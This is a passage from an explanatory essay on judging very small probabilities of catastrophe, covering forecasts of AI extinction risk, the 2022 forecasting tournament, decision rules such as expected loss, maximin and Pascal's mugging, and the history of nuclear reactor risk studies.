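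Six months before the explosion, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

Shuttles flew often enough for later flights to test the two estimates. NASA launched 110 more missions after *Challenger* and lost one, *Columbia*, in 2003. The chance of losing at least one was 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 0.1% if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA had redesigned the seals before these flights, which makes the managers' original estimate of 1 in 100,000 even less plausible.

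### The case against forecasts of AI extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, because nobody can run repeated trials of extinction. They held that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for this risk.

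Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the classes proposed for human extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, were far too different from it to be useful. They saw nothing in these cases that bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

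A forecaster with no past cases might still have a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The unknowns about AI concern technical progress and government, which nobody can model this way.

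The remaining option is subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork unless the forecaster has a relevant track record. They imagine someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The successful election forecasts would be no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

They also argued that policy based on such forecasts lacks legitimacy, because governments owe people a justification for burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, and "a forecaster said 10%" is not one. They did not object to researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own use.

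Other existential risks are also hard to estimate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. A common technique is to break an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents and multiply their probabilities. For example, a pandemic caused by influenza research would require a laboratory infection and then a failure to contain it. Two groups of scientists applied this simple model to the same risk, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Breaking the problem into steps did at least show critics which assumptions to dispute.

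### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that no realistic track record could reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. They asked how many forecasts it would take to show with 95% confidence that F is the better forecaster.

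The answer depends on the scoring rule for the forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G give different answers to only 1% of the questions. On those questions, G's expected disadvantage is around 0.01 under the log score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is around 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck causes much larger differences in their scores, and the number of forecasts needed to detect a disadvantage grows with the inverse of its square. Detecting G's would therefore take about 100 million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

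These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one may get luckier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score.

Even then, 99% of the questions wouldn't help distinguish F from G, because both give the same forecasts on them. Testing forecasters only on rare events is much more efficient. For example, one forecaster might say 0.1% and another 1% for each of a set of independent events whose true chance is 0.1%. Each event that doesn't happen shifts the evidence towards the 0.1% forecast by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, while each one that does happen shifts it towards the 1% forecast by a factor of 10. On average, the evidence favours the correct forecast by 20 to 1 after about 450 events.

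If a forecaster gives each of 450 events a 1% chance when the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that none of them will happen. Had the forecasts been right, four or five should happen. A few hundred suitable questions therefore make it quite easy to detect a forecaster who habitually makes this error.

Smaller probabilities take longer to check. Suppose somebody estimates the probability of each event in a class at 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 9 in 100,000, the point at which the regulator's ranking reverses. Detecting that error to the same standard would take about 4,300 events.

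The main obstacle is finding comparable events. Tests on hundreds of rare plane crashes or bankruptcies would show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate small probabilities, but not whether the forecaster understands AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes therefore still holds, although their figures of 10^8 and 10^12 overstate how hard it is to detect exaggeration in general.

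Some kinds of rare event offer many cases to study. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes a study that scored long-range forecasts of changes in national borders and in countries' nuclear status. Such changes are rare for any one country, but there are many countries to observe.

A company that runs a language model can go much further, because it can test the model on thousands of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting harmful outputs that never become likely during testing. The method measures the probability of a given output for each test query, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the far larger number of queries the model would receive in use. In forecasts of how often queries would cross a danger threshold, its average error was about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for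 a method that assumed a lognormal distribution. As with wars and epidemics, the result depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The method also requires a specified output and a sample of queries like those the model will receive in use, and there is no comparable sample for estimating the probability of human extinction.

### The tournament of 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate attempt to forecast existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that usually resolve within a couple of years. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion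 and had incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts and superforecasters were also far apart on the probability of extinction from any cause, with median estimates of 6% and 1% respectively.

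Neither group was a neutral sample. A reader of the announcement quoted the institute's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern that AI could cause human extinction is common among effective altruists. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' record comes from a programme that helped intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, so it gives little reason to trust them more on rare catastrophes. When Taleb and others criticised superforecasting as a way of assessing tail risks, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered that it was never meant for that. They called the two approaches complementary. Superforecasters, they said, aim for many correct warnings with few false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false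 alarms in order to catch dangers to the whole system.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the journal version of the results, suggests that the deadlock may have persisted because participants were looking for support for what they already believed rather than weighing evidence as ideal reasoners do. They were also forecasting on questions where no result could embarrass them for decades. Participants who were especially worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

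By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

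Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-term risks.

This check could not have revealed much about small probabilities. Even if all 38 questions had concerned events with a 0.1% chance, and none of the events had happened, the results would favour a forecaster who said 0.1% over one who said 1% by only 1.4 to 1. The errors about AI progress are more informative, but they concern what AI can do, and extinction also depends on whether people lose control of AI and what happens if they do.

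A later study suggests that these further steps account for most of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but they differed over how soon such systems would become dangerous. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group 40%. The groups' initial estimates of the risk by 2100 had been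 about 25 percentage points apart, and learning the answer to even the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

### How the question changes the answer

People's estimates of tiny probabilities can also depend on the answer format. The tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers showed respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

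The two answers differ by a factor of 600,000, and neither deserves much trust. People answering in percentages may favour numbers between 1 and 99, while those shown the examples may have been drawn towards very long odds. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even if the effect were only a factor of 100, the superforecasters' median could fall from 0.38% to about 4 in 100,000.

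*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) reports that people generally overestimate the chances of rare events, which gives some reason to suspect that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected the same because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. But the shuttle managers, who had a launch schedule to keep, underestimated their risk. To correct an estimate for bias, an analyst therefore needs to know who made it and what they stood to gain.

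Estimates of small probabilities can be informative. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in predicting mass atrocities, reported on a study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others replaced the exact numbers in geopolitical forecasts with verbal phrases or a few broad categories. This made the forecasts less accurate, and according to Friedman, precise numbers helped most with very rare events. However, researchers could score these forecasts, and it is not clear that precision also helps with questions that will never resolve.

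Karger said in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." A year later, his institute still listed better methods for such forecasts among its forthcoming work. Beard and colleagues recommended wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. This can expose misunderstandings, but the tournament's participants also read one another's reasons and did not change their estimates.

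### What happens without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government that declines to write down a number is still estimating the risk. Karger pointed out that officials who debate AI policy already assume either that the risks are large enough to matter or that they are not. A published estimate lets people see where they disagree. Price argued similarly that any decision in which doing nothing is an option has to rely on rough probabilities.

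Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to reject restrictions on AI development, on the grounds that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The advice depends on comparing two probabilities, but the essay gives neither.

This reply does not answer their point about legitimacy. Even if officials cannot avoid making implicit estimates, they may still owe the public a better reason for a ban than a survey of worried researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, while Price puts it on anyone who wants to dismiss a possible catastrophe, on the grounds that wrongly ignoring one would be far worse than a false alarm. A more accurate forecast would not settle this disagreement, because it is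 about which mistake is worse.

The precision an estimate needs also depends on the decision. If credible estimates of Harm B's probability ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, a factor of 100, every one of them would still favour the programme against B. If they ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, a factor of only 4, the regulator could not tell which programme would prevent more expected deaths.

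## Which rule should decide between the likely and the worst case?

Even if the regulator knew the exact probabilities, it would still need a rule for weighing them against the number of deaths. In the example so far, the assumed aim has been to minimise expected loss. Other possible rules are to ignore very small probabilities, to guard against the worst outcome however improbable, or to demand less proof of a danger the worse it would be. All of these rules have serious defenders, and all lead to strange choices in some cases.

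### Minimise expected loss

The case for minimising expected loss is strongest when similar choices come up many times. Suppose 10,000 regulators each face two harms like A and B, and all the harms are independent of one another. If they all fund the programme against A, they will prevent about 9 million deaths in total. If they all fund the programme against B, they will prevent 100 million on average, with only a 1 in 22,000 chance of preventing none.

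This argument does not cover every gamble. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagined a gamble with so small a chance of winning that people who accepted it 20 million times would almost certainly never win. For them, following expected value is almost sure to be the worse policy, even in the long run.

A more general argument starts from axioms of rational preference. One of them, transitivity, requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z. People who satisfy all the axioms act as if they were maximising the expected value of some measure of how good outcomes are. People who violate them may accept a series of trades that leaves them certain to lose. But the axioms do not require this measure to count every death equally. A regulator could satisfy them and still regard 10 million deaths as either more or less than 10,000 times as bad as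 1,000 deaths.

The main objection is that a tiny probability can determine the choice if the stakes are large enough. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a story based on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal admits a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however generous. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain of 100 happy days outweighs the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

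Pascal could have escaped by trusting the mugger less as the promises grew. He does this earlier in the story, when the mugger offers money and he sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. He may be wrong to later give every promise the same probability, because the mugger can always name a larger reward.

The problem also arises for losses. In Yudkowsky's original version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. A regulator who counts only people now alive avoids this problem, because the loss can't exceed about 8 billion deaths. A danger with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion then has an expected loss of less than a millionth of a death.

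The regulator becomes vulnerable to arguments from very small risks if it also counts everyone who might live in the future. Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguments about AI that count future people in this way. By that reasoning, they say, extinction is so unfathomably bad that reducing existential risk should be everyone's top priority all the time, however small the risk. They compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up on earth.

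### The price of rejecting tiny probabilities

Pascal acts on a view that philosophers call "fanaticism" or "recklessness". In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes fanaticism about harms as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Most people reject this view at first, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that rejecting it also has unwelcome consequences.

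In their example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in a billion trillion.

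Someone who would make every trade is reckless. Someone who refuses a trade is "timid", in Beckstead and Thomas's term, if no reward would be large enough to make up for the slight drop in probability. The only other response is to deny transitivity, holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first.

Timidity is hard to defend in detail. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that it would save 10,000 instead, except in 1% of the cases where it works, when it would save only 999. This looks like an obvious improvement. But after 1,000 such changes, each saving many more people in most cases and one fewer in that same 1%, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and saves nobody in the 0.1% of cases that were made worse. Anyone who approved every change has accepted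 a lower probability of success in return for a larger benefit, which a timid person must at some point refuse to do.

One way to be timid is to set an upper limit on how good the world can be. The value of helping people would then depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world would already be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would hardly matter. A limit on how bad the world can be would mean that further deaths eventually counted for almost nothing, which Beckstead and Thomas found even less plausible.

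They found recklessness no easier to accept. Given weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain. On a reckless view, a gamble can also be better than any of its possible results. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but every actual prize is finite, so a reckless player would always prefer another game to the winnings.

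*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) treats accepting fanaticism as less bad than rejecting it. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against fanaticism, but he gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

Wilkinson's most elaborate argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and judges that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is no better than a modest benefit for certain. This person cares about the total value of everything that ever happens. That total includes the lives people led in the Indus Valley, which historians know little about. If the uncertainty about the value of those lives is spread widely enough, the risky option has at least as good a chance as the safe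 one of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. The person must then prefer the risky option, while knowing that learning the truth about those lives, whatever it was, would remove this preference. Wilkinson thought it absurd to hold such a preference.

The argument's premises conflict. One is that nobody should prefer an option if they know that, whatever they learned, they would not prefer it. Another is that an option with better chances of good results is better. Kosonen shows that these two premises together imply that fanaticism is false. She concludes that the paradoxes force people to give up some principle of rationality that seems compelling.

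### Ignore very small probabilities

The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed in 1777 treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy 56-year-old man has roughly that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should ignore very small probabilities whatever the stakes.

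At 1 in 1,000, Harm B is above Buffon's threshold, so the regulator would still fund the programme against it. For these two harms, Buffon's rule and expected loss give the same answer at almost any probability of B, because the expected losses are equal when that probability is 9 in 100,000, just below the threshold. If B could kill 8 billion people, the two rules would disagree over a much wider range. Expected loss would favour the programme against B down to a probability of about 1 in 9 million, but a regulator who followed Buffon would stop funding it below 1 in 10,000.

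Monton's best argument is that people live only once. An individual does not face enough gambles for the gains and losses to average out, and someone who keeps betting on tiny chances will probably end up poor. Wilkinson found this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less convincing for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a great many people. Even very improbable bets will pay off if enough people make them often enough.

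The philosopher Nicholas Smith gave a different reason for ignoring very small probabilities. Nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so he argued that a sensible rule must allow a margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they should also be free to ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replied that Smith's rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore outcomes below some small probability, they may also ignore those below twice that probability, then three times, and eventually all outcomes.

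Any threshold is also arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it can depend on how an analyst describes the risk. If Harm B could happen in 20 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, a regulator who considered them separately would ignore all of them, although their combined probability is 1 in 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out that almost any outcome can be divided in this way, because it can always happen in slightly different versions.

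Kosonen examines several versions of the rule that are meant to avoid such problems. Naive discounting, as she calls it, ignores improbable individual outcomes and is open to this kind of splitting. State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that which states people ignore still depends on how they describe the world, and that ignoring states makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

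Tail discounting is more promising. For each outcome, the regulator estimates the probability that things will turn out at least that badly, and ignores the outcome only if that probability is below the threshold. (Ignored outcomes can still break ties.) Splitting Harm B into 20 parts no longer makes a difference, because the chance of at least 10 million deaths is 1 in 1,000 however an analyst divides the harm.

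The threshold is still a problem because, under Buffon's figure, a regulator would rather accept a chance of 8 billion deaths just below 1 in 10,000 than a chance of a single death just above it. Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from others. A vague threshold avoids a sudden jump, but regulators would still have to decide what to do about risks close to it.

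Tail discounting can also make people lose money by changing their minds. Suppose the regulator can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10 million, and prefers the second. Now suppose neither programme can start without parliament's approval, and the chance of approval is 1%. The chance of saving 10 million falls to 1 in 100,000, so the regulator ignores it and pays a small fee to switch to the programme that saves 1,000. If parliament approves, the regulator will want to pay another fee to switch back. Whatever parliament does, the regulator is worse off than if they had never switched. Kosonen calls this kind of case a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities, and considers whether people could avoid the loss by committing to a plan.

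Cibinel argued in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that no precise version of the rule of ignoring very small probabilities will work. Each version either produces verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was meant to prevent, or leads people to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Letting the probability threshold vary with the context does not help.

### Guard against the worst outcome

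Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 10 million deaths from Harm B if the regulator funds the programme against A, and 1,000 deaths from Harm A if the regulator funds the one against B. A regulator who follows maximin therefore funds the programme against B, and would do so even if the probability of Harm B were 1 in a trillion.

The rule's main attraction is that it needs no probabilities, which makes it suitable for dangers whose probability nobody knows. Its obvious weakness is that it ignores probabilities even when people do know them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to keep the attraction without the weakness in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, he argued that maximin is reasonable if four conditions hold:

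- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they would find unacceptable.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The regulator's case does not meet all of these conditions. Even if B's probability were pure guesswork, a regulator who funded the programme against B would give up a 90% chance of saving 1,000 people, and few regulators would say they cared little about that. Gardiner's argument would apply if Harm A were a modest financial loss and nobody could estimate B's probability.

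The fourth condition keeps the rule from applying to Pascal's mugger, because his magic powers are not realistic. But deciding what counts as realistic requires at least a rough judgment of probability, so Gardiner's principle cannot avoid probabilities entirely.

His principle is one of many versions of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has established its probability. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is mild. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

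The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid both action and inaction, because both can carry serious risks. A country that closes its nuclear power stations to prevent a meltdown may burn more coal, which also kills people. If an agency delays a new drug in case it is dangerous, patients may die for lack of treatment. Sunstein thought people manage to apply the principle only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

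Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI could increase existential risk is a similar objection. If they are right, a rule against raising existential risk would forbid the restrictions it seems to require.

Sunstein still supported precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. For these, he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle," under which regulators should identify the worst case under each option and choose the option that eliminates the worst of them. They should also consider how much this would cost and whether it would create new dangers.

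The philosopher Daniel Steel replied to the charge of paralysis in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a precaution should be proportionate to the danger, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. To apply these tests, people have to state how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it must be, before the principle applies.

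Suppose the regulator adopts the rule "prevent any harm that has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people". Both harms qualify, but there is only enough money for one programme, so the regulator will break the rule whichever it funds. This is the paralysis Sunstein described. Raising the threshold to 1 million deaths makes the policy consistent, because only B then qualifies, but it also decides the question in B's favour. Steel's tests can rule out an incoherent policy, but the regulator still has to justify the higher threshold.

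### Demand less proof as the stakes rise

Price's rule is about which dangers people should take seriously in the first place. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation" and suggested "big bang, low bar".

For example, the regulator might decide to investigate any harm with an expected loss of more than 100 deaths. Harm A, which would kill 1,000 people, would need a probability above 10% to qualify, and Harm B would need one above only 1 in 100,000. Both qualify easily. The regulator does the same arithmetic as for expected loss, but uses it to decide what to investigate rather than what to fund.

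Price argues that the standard of proof should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

He applied this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which called on people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He argued that the journal's editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the predictions of doom, especially since some of the field's leading scientists took them seriously, though he did not claim that the predictions were right. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. At that probability, a catastrophe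 that would kill 8 billion people has an expected loss of 800 deaths, slightly less than the expected loss from Harm A.

If the standard for taking a warning seriously falls without limit as the predicted harm grows, anyone can demand attention by describing a large enough disaster, as Pascal's mugger does. Price accepted this as a reasonable objection, but answered that people should consider the expertise of whoever issues the warning, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

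Narayanan and Kapoor reach the opposite conclusion about who must prove their case. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants to restrict AI must therefore justify the estimates behind the restriction, especially if it mainly burdens some people. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

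Price's own examples give them some support. A false alarm in an emergency room usually takes up a few hours and requires some tests, but a ban on a technology is closer to a court's verdict, because the state forces people to give something up. The two positions are compatible when the question is whether to investigate a danger, since research restricts almost nobody. They conflict when a government has to decide on a restriction before research can establish how large the danger is.

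A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out a gap in their advice. When nobody knows how large the risk is, governments should also check that their policies would be good enough if it turned out to be high.

### When the rules agree

The table shows which programme the regulator would fund under three of the rules if Harm A stayed the same and Harm B varied. It leaves out Price's rule, which does not rank programmes.

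| Deaths from B | B's probability | Lower expected loss | Ignore below 1 in 10,000 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | Against B | Against B | Against B |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | Against A | Against A | Against B |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Against B | Against A | Against B |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | Against A | Against A | Against B |

All three rules favour the programme to prevent a catastrophe if the catastrophe's probability is above the threshold, its expected loss exceeds that of the competing harm, and the programme works without creating a comparable danger. If the probabilities in the second and fourth rows were reliable, maximin would not apply there under Gardiner's conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not apply if the programme restricts nobody.

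If people use Buffon's threshold, disputes about tiny probabilities therefore begin at about 1 in 10,000. Above that, a regulator can disagree with the estimate or the cost of the programme, but has no reason to ignore the danger just because it is improbable. The disputes end where the catastrophe's expected loss falls below that of Harm A, and that point depends on whose lives count. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it is about 1 in 9 million, even for a catastrophe that kills them all. If the 10 million billion future lives in Bostrom's estimate count too, it is about 1 in 11 trillion. Under a rule based on expected loss, every probability matters, however small, only when the stakes have no limit, as with Pascal's mugger or the infinite losses in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

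In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 38 times Buffon's threshold, and the AI experts' median was 300 times the threshold. People who accept either estimate do not need fanaticism to justify acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider such estimates worthless, object to the evidence rather than the decision rule. However, the survey respondents who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 30 million, and at that level the choice of rule would matter a great deal.

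A danger can also be fairly likely while any one person has only a tiny chance of preventing it. If the risk of extinction is 3%, a government programme that removes a hundredth of it lowers the probability by 3 in 10,000, while a donor who removes a millionth of it lowers it by 3 in 100 million. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this point in a new version of the mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer on the grounds that an everyday act has an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's future.

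A post on the EA Forum compares work on such dangers to voting, which people do not usually consider irrational even though a single vote almost never decides an election. Kosonen discusses whether people who ignore small probabilities should consider what they can achieve together rather than alone. If a million donors could together remove the 3% risk, but each ignored their own contribution as too small to matter, none would give and the risk would stay at 3%.

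## What happened when other technologies were judged by one basis or the other?

Unlike the regulator in the example, officials who plan for real dangers seldom have a probability that everyone trusts. They usually pick a scenario and prepare for it instead. Nuclear power has the longest record of such choices, including some scenarios that were too mild and others that were too severe.

### Nuclear power and the great pipe break

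American reactor designers started from a limited worst case. Until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the industry commonly called its extreme scenario the "maximum credible accident", according to Mounfield in *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants*. For water-cooled reactors, the standard scenario was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers reasoned that a plant that could survive this could survive any smaller leak. The regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile still defines loss-of-coolant accidents as breaks of every size up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe.

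In 1957, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a pipe break at a nuclear reactor could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to put this figure in context. It polled experts and gave the probability as about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact value (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

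An update in 1965 produced an even worse scenario, with perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the AEC did not publish it. Contractors had also tried to estimate the probability of a major accident, and their estimates ranged from 1 in 500 years of operation to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered these figures useless.

General Electric, which built reactors, warned in the late 1960s that regulators were overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. It had a commercial reason to say so, because it wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to rely more on emergency cooling and less on strong containment buildings. It also gave an implausibly low probability, less than 1 in 400 trillion, that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. Experts in three countries put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

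In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better study of reactor accident risks. Many of the commission's leaders hoped he would reassure the public. The result was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with an initial failure, such as a leak, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and traces the failure back to pumps, valves and human errors. Industry records show how often such parts fail, so the team could calculate the probability of each path to a meltdown even though no commercial reactor of this type had melted down.

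A simplified example shows why this mattered. Suppose the largest pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, a small leak occurs once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling fails 1% of the time in either case. Small leaks will then cause ten times as many meltdowns as large breaks. A large break starts an accident more violently, but a meltdown is dangerous whichever one causes it.

The team put the probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 50 times the one-in-a-million figure regulators were used to. According to Wellock, the risk came mainly from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once. But the team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. It estimated that 100 reactors together had a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that would quickly kill 1,000 people or more, about the same as the chance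 of a meteorite doing so.

### The review and the accident

The comparison with meteorites appeared in an executive summary that far more people read than the study itself. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. Its main criticism was that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had said that its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five either way.

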